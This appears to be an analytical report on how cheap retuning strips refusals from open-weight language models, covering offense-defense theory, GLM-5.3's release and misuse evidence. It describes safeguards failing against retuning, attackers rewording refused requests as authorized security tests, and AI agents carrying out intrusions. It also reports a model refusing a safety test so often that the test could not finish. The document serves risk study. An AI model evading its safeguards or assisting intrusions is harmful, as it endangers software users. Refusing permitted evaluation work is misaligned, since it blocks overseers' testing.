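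If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time, they would score 0.52 and 0.81 for dangerous ability. The real difference in knowledge is probably bigger, because guessing gets a quarter of these questions right. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, the smallest knew 40% of the answers and the largest knew 80%. With refusals in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer that tested only the version it planned to release would miss the increase.

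The measure is crude because it judges accuracy by harmless multiple-choice questions. Retuning lowered the quality of written answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, but the multiple-choice scores didn't show this loss. The software handles models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight GPUs, so it couldn't strip one as large as GLM-5.3 without changes.

Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their models by mid-2025 and found no sign that any of them had tested stripped versions. Cost can't have been much of an obstacle at a few dollars for a mid-sized model. But a test prevents harm only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel a release because of the result.

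### Giving defenders a head start

Security teams need help with tasks that would be alarming if a stranger asked for them, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack to find out how serious the flaw is. A developer can give vetted teams a version of its model with fewer restrictions. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organizations. Those teams get much of what they would want from a stripped model, but Anthropic keeps the weights and can end their access.

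Anthropic first offered an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders had roughly four to five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on its own.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders who get early access therefore have a shorter head start in which to find flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes.

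Z.ai tried a shorter version of the same approach. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai gave selected security partners access while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

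The weights came out on August 28. A two-week delay is enough time to fix some urgent flaws, but it is only about a tenth of the head start that UK AISI measured. Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, but it can enforce that restriction only on its own service. According to Axios, the company acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the published weights.

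GLM-5.3's license gives defenders little extra protection against behavior stripping. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the license requires a security review only from organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. Few companies are that large, and they are among the least likely to host a stripped model.

Z.ai argues that vetting leaves out people who need protection, such as small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. That is a weakness of programs like Glasswing, which favor organizations that a developer already knows and trusts. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But it could run those scans on its own servers without publishing the weights. Publishing them lets defenders use the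 model privately and without permission, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, but it gives attackers the same benefit.

### Why cheap safety tuning goes unused

Some open-weight developers release models that refuse few of the requests that worry security researchers. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

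CAISI got a more mixed result with GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building attacks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai had evidently trained the model to refuse openly malicious requests, but had either left much of the harder safety training undone or decided to allow the tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose.

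Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and no results from tests of its safeguards. It says it did more for GLM-5.3, including training the model to reject malicious tasks and adding systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. The released model refused most clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests, but Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists results from 16 tests of ability and none from tests of safeguards.

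The price of training doesn't explain this. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion. A million dollars for safety tuning would have been less than 1% of that revenue. The company also had plenty of post-training capacity. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its improvement came from post-training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

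Refusals have another cost, which cheaper training doesn't reduce. A developer that considers only its own interests will add them if

*B* > *T* + *L*

where *B* is what the developer gains from a safer model, *T* is the cost of the training and *L* is the business it loses when the model turns customers away. Suppose *T* is $1 million and *L* is $5 million. If training becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls only from $6 million to $5.1 million, or by 15%.

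The lost business may be substantial. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears that restrictions on security work will drive customers from US companies to Chinese rivals. Better training could reduce *L* by teaching a model to tell defenders from attackers, but both often make the same requests, and a model can't reliably check who is asking.

The gain, *B*, is often small for an open-weight developer because other people suffer most of the harm from misuse, and the developer knows that anyone can strip the refusals. Governments haven't done much to change this. Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't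 cover open ones.

Incentives can differ between developers and change over time. OpenAI paid for extensive testing of gpt-oss, perhaps because an incident involving that model would also have damaged its much larger business of serving models through an API. Two months after releasing GLM-5.2 with no published safety framework, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. Training hadn't become dramatically cheaper in between, but the newer model was much better at hacking, and Axios reports that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

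## What does offense-defense reasoning predict as costs fall?

Offense-defense theory compares how hard it is to attack something with how hard it is to defend. Military scholars developed it to explain wars, and researchers have since applied it to hacking and AI. Cheaper tools don't always help the same side. In some conflicts, extra effort by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Refusals in a downloadable model probably don't follow that pattern, because the developer can't keep strengthening them after release.

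### What the balance measures

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the *offense-defense balance* as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million to take territory from a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio favors the defender.

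Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extend the idea to other conflicts, including hacking, with a function

*S* = *F*(*A*, *D*)

where *A* is what the attacker invests, *D* is what the defender invests and *S* is the success the attacker can expect. Each balance applies only to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. Other authors use the term for the amount of damage or the incentive to attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that an overall verdict for one side is much use.

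Cheap post-training affects at least two contests. In the contest over refusals, a developer tries to keep a model's refusals in place and someone else tries to remove them. In the contest over harm, some people use stripped models to do damage, and others, such as software maintainers and health agencies, try to prevent it. A security researcher who strips a model is an attacker in the first contest but may be a defender in the second.

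### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the outcome can depend on how much attackers and defenders do, as well as on the ratio of their spending. Halving all prices lets both sides do twice as much with the same money, so it could change the outcome even if the ratio stays the same. Falling prices wouldn't matter if the balance were a fixed ratio. In that case, an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million would need $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million.

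Their simplest example is a wall along a border. Half a wall achieves little, because the attacker can go around it. If both sides double their spending, the defender can finish the wall and block that route.

They find a similar pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and fixed it. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The number the attacker can expect to use is

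*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better search tools help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and then they help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. If AI tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender does even better, because the attacker finds fewer flaws that the defender has missed.

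Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- The defender wins at any point it covers fully.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, but one gap is enough for some success.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits its target. If one side fires 10 missiles and the other fires 10 interceptors, two hit on average. If each side fires 100, 20 hit, so more spending by both sides keeps helping the attacker.

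### Refusals as a defense

Protecting refusals in an open-weight model seems similar to missile defense, because a retuner needs only one successful attempt. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to change billions of weights, and the safeguards TAR and SEAM failed worst against attacks their developers hadn't trained them to resist. Training against abliteration helped only modestly.

Timing makes Garfinkel and Dafoe's models fit this case even less well. The models have a single round, in which both sides make all their investments. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, though they haven't explored this in depth. That seems reasonable if both sides can act in every round, but a developer's work on a set of released weights ends on the day of release.

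Suppose the defender in the software example finds 50 of the 100 flaws and then has to stop. An attacker who also finds 50 can use 25 of them. If cheaper tools later let the attacker find all 100, the attacker can use 50. The defender never reaches the point where more effort on both sides would have helped it.

An API-served model fits the software example better, because its provider can keep correcting it. But the provider may never find nearly all jailbreaks, because people can phrase a request in endless ways and each update may create new weaknesses. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear.

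The software example can also apply to what happens after someone strips a model. If criminals use the stripped model to look for flaws in programs, maintainers can search the same programs with models that are at least as good. Falling costs could therefore indefinitely favor people who remove refusals, while eventually favoring people who defend software against hacking.

### When publishing helps attackers

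In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Some critics borrowed the argument from computer security that openness helps defenders more than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when that is true. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same factors, and also on whether a good fix exists and how easily it spreads.

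Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the vendor can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in other fields are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

A published method for removing refusals can help developers prepare their next model, and a provider may learn from it about the model it already serves. For open-weight models that people have already downloaded, the situation is more like the master-key problem, but it may be even harder to fix, because building owners want secure locks, while people who strip a model don't want its refusals back.

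Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." For refusal removal, who falls in that zone depends on what someone publishes. A paper helps people who can turn it into working code, a tool helps people who can run it, and a finished model helps almost anyone who can download it.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing research is more likely to do net harm in AI than in computer security, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that software updates can't change, such as trusting a familiar voice. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone.

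### Who gets a new ability first?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets better performance for the same money.

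Suppose a model gains some dangerous ability once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. As efficiency improves, the biggest spender reaches that level first, then a medium-sized company, and finally an individual. By then, the biggest spender has moved well beyond it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers can use this advantage for defense, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

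A better-funded developer's lead may not last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one whose budget starts at the same amount and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Better chips and methods help both, but each further increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement. By the paper's formula, the gap between the two models' ability to predict text grows for about 3.3 years and then shrinks. With an older estimate of how performance grows with computing power, the gap grows for about ten years before shrinking.

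*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this result depends on the measure. Models trained on small budgets eventually catch up on any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. If the measure has no maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the leaders can stay ahead indefinitely.

A bigger budget gives no lasting lead in removing refusals, because compliance rates can't exceed 100% and cheap retuning has already brought several models close to that. A better model can remain an advantage in finding flaws before an opponent does. Some dangers depend on a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through a harmful task, further improvement may matter less than how many people have the model.

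Pilz and colleagues' basic model fits open weights poorly because it assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. As they acknowledge, publishing the weights gives a model's abilities to everyone at once. Someone who strips an open-weight model benefits from pretraining that its developer paid for. The time defenders have therefore depends mainly on when a comparable open-weight model comes out. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models, and the UK's AI Security Institute later measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking.

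The access effect still applies when someone retuning an open model has to add something the model lacks, such as knowledge of a subject its developer filtered out of the training data. Each time training gets cheaper, more people can afford to add it.

### What developers do with the savings

Developers could spend their savings on safety or on making models more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer divides its computing power between the two. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and better safety reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. A developer's performance *p* and safety *s* are

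*p* = *B* *X*ₚ^β and *s* = *A* *X*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ)

where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing power spent on each. The constants *A* and *B* set how productive that spending is, and α and β set how quickly the returns grow. The last constant, θ, sets how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. The value of *s* gives the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster.

If cheaper computing lets a developer double both kinds of spending, the odds of avoiding a disaster, *s*, change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. They fall by 16% if θ is 1.5, because the extra safety work doesn't keep up with the extra danger. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

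Nobody has measured θ for language models, but GLM-5.3 is an example of why it could be high. Post-training raised its score on a test of building attacks to more than double its predecessor's, which made its safeguards more important. But Jensen and colleagues' model is about disasters that developers cause, and it assumes a fixed number of competitors. It therefore doesn't account for more people taking part, which is one of the main effects of lower prices.

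### An illustration with numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how cost, copying and the number of people able to retune a model interact. Suppose 10,000 people have the skill, and all prices fall by 90%.

| Task | Cost before | People who can afford it | Cost after | People who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common refusal removal | $1 | 10,000 | $0.10 | 10,000 |
| Specialized retuning | $10,000 | 50 | $1,000 | 500 |
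| Full safety program | $1 million | 2 | $100,000 | 10 |

After costs fall, a safety program still costs 100 times as much as specialized retuning, but ten times as many people can afford the retuning and five times as many can afford the safety program. The number who can afford common refusal removal stays the same because everyone could already afford it.

Copying makes even a small number of retuners important, because one public release can supply everyone else. If each of the 10,000 people independently strips and shares a model with probability *p*, the chance of at least one release is

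1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000

| Probability per person | Expected releases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | About 63% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 100 | Almost exactly 100% |

Falling costs affect the chance of a release only slightly for common refusal removal, but much more for rare, specialized retuning. For refusal removal, a probability of 0.001 per person already makes a release almost certain, so a tenfold increase in the number of people who can afford it hardly changes anything. For specialized retuning, suppose each person who can afford it has a 0.2% chance of doing it and sharing the result. The chance of a release is then about 10% with 50 such people and about 63% with 500.

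Even when releases are already common, lower costs can still make the first one come sooner. If ten releases are spread randomly over a year, the first comes after about five weeks on average. With a hundred, it comes after about four days. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days, so lower costs can't shorten the wait much for prominent models.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that good intentions don't solve this problem, because a group acts more often than it should when each member can act alone for the common good. Even if 9,990 of the 10,000 people in the example decided that publishing a stripped model would do more harm than good, there would still be ten releases. One person's restraint would make no difference, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like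 their whole field to make.

People don't decide independently whether to strip and release a model. A convenient new tool makes them all more likely to do so, which can turn an unlikely release into a likely one. People may also not bother to strip a model if a good stripped copy already exists, but that reduces only the number of later releases, not the chance of the first.

Safeguards can spread by copying too. A company can reuse the repair example that other researchers found or a classifier that Mistral published. But Tse and colleagues note that a fix for an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. If 99% of 10,000 businesses install a fix, 100 remain unprotected, while a single stripped copy is available to everyone who wants it.

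### Who can still respond?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the underlying problem, because people can also fine-tune the refusals out of models served through an API. Researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples for less than $0.20. But the provider can withdraw the altered model, so the attacker doesn't get a permanent copy.

Once a stripped model is public, the only defenses left are outside the model, and they vary by field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts Chrome, which gets frequent updates, with critical infrastructure, which is patched slowly and where an attacker may need only one overlooked flaw. In biology, a treatment for an engineered pathogen could take far longer to develop than the pathogen itself. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity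 and that AI may increase it.

Some defenses don't depend on the attacker's model. Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop someone who has dangerous knowledge but still needs materials. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of a release depends partly on how well society can absorb the harm. A model could therefore become acceptable to release once hospitals and utilities have prepared.

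*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in security. In the software example, if an attacker improves from finding 10 flaws to finding all 100 but the company still finds only 10, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises from 9 to 90.

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage in hacking, at least in the short term. This is consistent with either the early stages of offensive-then-defensive scaling or a permanent advantage for attackers.

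### When the cost of retuning isn't the obstacle

Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams and well-resourced groups. Ordinary users can download what the other groups publish, so the cost of retuning doesn't limit them. Most of them also don't want to hurt anyone, and the price of computing doesn't affect that.

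Even for the largest models, cheaper stripping may save little overall, because most of the money goes on running the model. If an experienced team spends $1,200 to strip a model the size of GLM-5.3 and then rents GPUs at $20 an hour for 30 days, the rental costs $14,400, or 92% of the total. A tenfold fall in the cost of stripping would reduce the total by about 7%, whereas the same fall in rental costs would reduce it by 83%.

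The cost of using a model of a given ability has fallen quickly. Gundlach and colleagues assume it falls ninefold each year, the slowest estimate they considered. At that rate, the month's work would cost $1,600 a year later, probably on a smaller model of equal ability. Prices can rise, as Tinker's did in July 2026. But if the longer trend continues, cheaper use of stripped models will expand misuse more than cheaper retuning will.

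## How much harm has cheap retuning caused so far?

People use stripped language models for pornography and hacking, but there is little public evidence that these models have led to serious crimes that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The attackers in two large hacking campaigns used commercial AI services, according to reports in October 2026. By then, open-weight models had come close to the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April. So either stripped models have added little harm so far, or much of the harm goes unrecorded.

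### Harm compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much an open model adds to the risk that already exists from closed models, search engines and other tools. They call this *marginal risk*. For stripped models, the corresponding harm is

marginal harm = harm with stripped models available − harm without them

Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks in a year, all using stripped models. If they could have carried out 95 of those with a commercial chatbot or by hand, the stripped models added five. Nobody can directly observe how many attacks would have succeeded without stripped models, and Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate the marginal risk for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

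Estimates of the harm from retuning also have to separate it from the harm caused by releasing the weights. If an open-weight model would have helped an attacker without any changes, publishing it may have added to the harm, but retuning it didn't.

The clearest harm from retuning so far comes from adapters that let image models depict real people, which a general model often can't do. With language models, people can nearly always get the same text another way.

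### Services built on uncensored models

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for uncensored models that a search by name would miss. They used the fact that most models on Hugging Face are derived from other models. For example, a model trained on a dataset known for harmful content is probably uncensored, even if its description doesn't mention refusals.

The researchers collected 17,104 models and linked each one to the models and datasets it came from. They labeled 1,218 models as uncensored, another 1,218 as safety-trained, and 171 datasets by type. A neural network then used the labels and links to classify the rest. It identified 11,598 models as uncensored. It was right about 99% of the time on the labeled models, compared with 74% for a keyword search.

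Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 84 of the uncensored models and 22 safety-trained ones. On average, the uncensored models answered 69% of the requests and the safety-trained models answered 23%. For requests about malware, the rates were 89% and 30%. The researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, which may have missed some, so the true compliance rates may be lower.

Total downloads of the 11,598 models are a poor measure of demand for models without refusals. Many of the models were never stripped, because Lin and colleagues also counted models that never had safeguards. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million. Seven general-purpose models from Mistral and the nonprofit EleutherAI account for some 73 million of those, or 40%. The most popular model on the list was the base version of Mistral 7B, with 20 million downloads. The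 list also includes R1 1776, Perplexity's model for discussing subjects censored in China.

The evidence about services is more direct. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. The applications offered erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, hacking help and malicious code, and some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If all 14,000 paid, the service would take in about $280,000 a month.

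Researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced members shared scripts and instructions for building cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, paid chatbots marketed to criminals. WormGPT itself reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early EleutherAI model that had not been trained to refuse requests. Criminals who wanted help with phishing emails therefore had an uncensored model before abliteration existed.

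This is good evidence that people build businesses on uncensored models, including some that sell illegal material. It doesn't show how many people the hacking tools hurt. Lin and colleagues count erotic role-play between adults as malicious, although it is legal in many countries. The sample is also small, with 32 listings on three forums.

### Anecdotes

The NPR report that WYSU republished in May 2026 describes several individual cases. Some people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing in the United States. The security company Alice found a forum user who wanted to make scam calls with AI and asked how to get around a model's refusals. Another user recommended a tool that removes refusals.

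These anecdotes are weak evidence of harm. The people on X and in the chat room were describing their own activities, and nobody appears to have checked their accounts. The forum exchange shows that someone gave advice, but it doesn't show that a scam followed. NPR also notes that people have planned mass violence using popular chatbots whose refusals had not been removed. Even if the bombing claim is true, an ordinary chatbot or a search engine might have provided the same information.

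### Ability sets the stakes

Stripping a model's safety behavior gives users access only to abilities the model already has, and dangerous abilities grow with model size. A stripped model that writes passable phishing emails adds little to what criminals can already do, but one that builds working attacks on widely used software could substitute for a skill that few people have.

GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published on August 28, 2026, is the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview at building working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times. If both models made the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

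Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but other testers also found a large improvement in the model's hacking ability. In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, Fasano and colleagues report. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

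The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, which are harder to carry out than building a single exploit. The model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it less dependable for criminals.

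### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test on GLM-5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier.

One of those networks had about 20 machines and took 32 steps to complete, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer networks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results may overstate how well either model would do against a well-protected company.

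*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the closed models by 6 to 7 months on an index that combines several hacking tests. Anthropic's exploit test suggests a shorter lag, since GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after the company announced Mythos Preview. The two estimates use different tests and models, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap is closing. Both imply that defenders have months rather than years before open-weight models match a closed model's hacking ability.

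UK AISI estimated that a full run on one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but the model didn't get as far.

### Attacking Firefox for $1,000

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on real software. Developers of open-source browsers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw.

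The researchers, working for Epoch AI, tested this on the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, using only information available when each version came out. GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six. In each case, just opening a web page would have let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

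Preparation was much more expensive. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment and early experiments, and about the same on Google Chrome, which GLM-5.3 failed to break. An attacker with less money might not have got as far. But others could reuse a working setup, so many attackers could share the cost of preparation, just as they could share the cost of stripping a model.

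Ament and colleagues never encountered a refusal from Z.ai or any other provider. They described the work as a security exercise but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. Removing the model's refusals, which cost Anthropic $4,400, would not have helped them. The experiment therefore shows a risk from publishing a capable model with weak safeguards, but provides little evidence about the risk from retuning it.

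The researchers reported a previously unknown Firefox flaw that the most recent attacks relied on. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which made the browser safer for all its users.

### Lambert's prediction

In *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 6, 2026), Nathan Lambert argued that experience had disproved the most alarming warnings about open-weight models. He thought GLM-5.3, released more than a month earlier, had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos Preview, yet he saw "little public evidence that much has changed." He wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected security incidents to become more frequent, but not to reach a new scale.

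The argument has the merit of treating the warnings as predictions that could turn out to be wrong, but 39 days was too short a time to test them. Criminals first have to learn to use a new model, and investigators then have to discover what they did with it.

Later in October, a rush of disclosures that people in the industry called "Black October" revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including the development platform GitLab. Hackers also reportedly stole billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) responded on October 30 that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive, difficult repairs, and that some people in AI safety had described the danger reasonably.

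Lambert still thinks others have exaggerated. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. So far, Lambert sees technology companies having to work much harder on security, but not public infrastructure failing. He doesn't think the Binance theft is decisive, because cryptocurrency companies have been losing money to hackers for years.

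Black October is hard to interpret because a disclosure can mean that a defender found the flaw first. If AI has made flaws easier to find, disclosures will rise whether attackers or defenders do most of the searching.

### Attacks reported since

The most detailed evidence of how criminals use AI comes from a server that some of them left exposed. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found 8,257 messages there from partners of two ransomware groups. The partners had targeted about 62 organizations. AI agents carried out the intrusions, and a person approved each step. The agents ran on commercial models that the attackers reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. When a model refused a request, the attackers usually reworded it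 as an authorized security test.

Another attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a campaign that stole over 628,000 Ukrainian records from four organizations, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026). Claude Code's model runs on Anthropic's servers, but the company's control over the weights evidently didn't prevent the theft.

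Attackers also used AI in breaches involving PHP2Shell, one of the flaws behind Black October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) names a group linked to China as the suspect. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes signs that an AI agent took part in a breach at a European government body. Such signs can show that an attacker used AI without showing whether anyone had altered the model.

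| Case | AI involved | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware partners | Commercial models through OpenRouter | About 62 organizations targeted |
| CyberXero | Claude Code | More than 628,000 records stolen |
| PHP2Shell, United States | AI-assisted attack | 25 servers taken over |
| PHP2Shell, Europe | Signs of an AI agent | Password data exposed |

In the two cases where the source of the AI is known, the attackers paid for access to a service. This is evidence against the idea that serious criminals depend on stripped models they run themselves, but two cases are too few to establish what most criminals do.

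### Why the recorded harm may be low

Stripped models may do a lot of harm that nobody traces to them. People can run them offline, and the developer never sees the requests. When someone misuses Claude, Anthropic can search its logs, so the public record will overrepresent misuse of commercial services.

This effect could reverse the apparent pattern. Suppose investigators identify the model in 20% of attacks that use a commercial service and 1% of those that use a private stripped model. Ten published cases of the first kind would then imply about 50 attacks, and one of the second would imply about 100.

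Most of the damage from stripped models would be noticed even without logs showing that a model was involved. A company knows when ransomware has locked its files, whether or not a model wrote it. If stripped models had caused many more attacks, total losses should have risen, even if nobody could explain why. Logs matter more for harms that victims may not recognize, such as a scam call with an artificial voice, and for plans that police stop early.

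Slow investigations explain more of Lambert's early result. Suppose attacks were spread evenly over the 39 days before his October 6 post, and investigators took an average of 90 days to publish their findings, with some cases much quicker than others. Only about 19% of the attacks would have been public by then. If attacks continued at the same rate, the share would be 39% after 99 days, in early December. A month without public cases was therefore weak evidence of safety, though the evidence gets stronger with each further month without one.

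Attackers may also lack other skills or resources. Lambert points out that even with a working Firefox exploit, an attacker still has to get victims to visit the page containing it. The ransomware partners had mixed results against companies' security software, according to their own records. Reused passwords helped them most. One reused password opened a victim's remote access, servers and backups, so a better exploit would have made little difference in that case.

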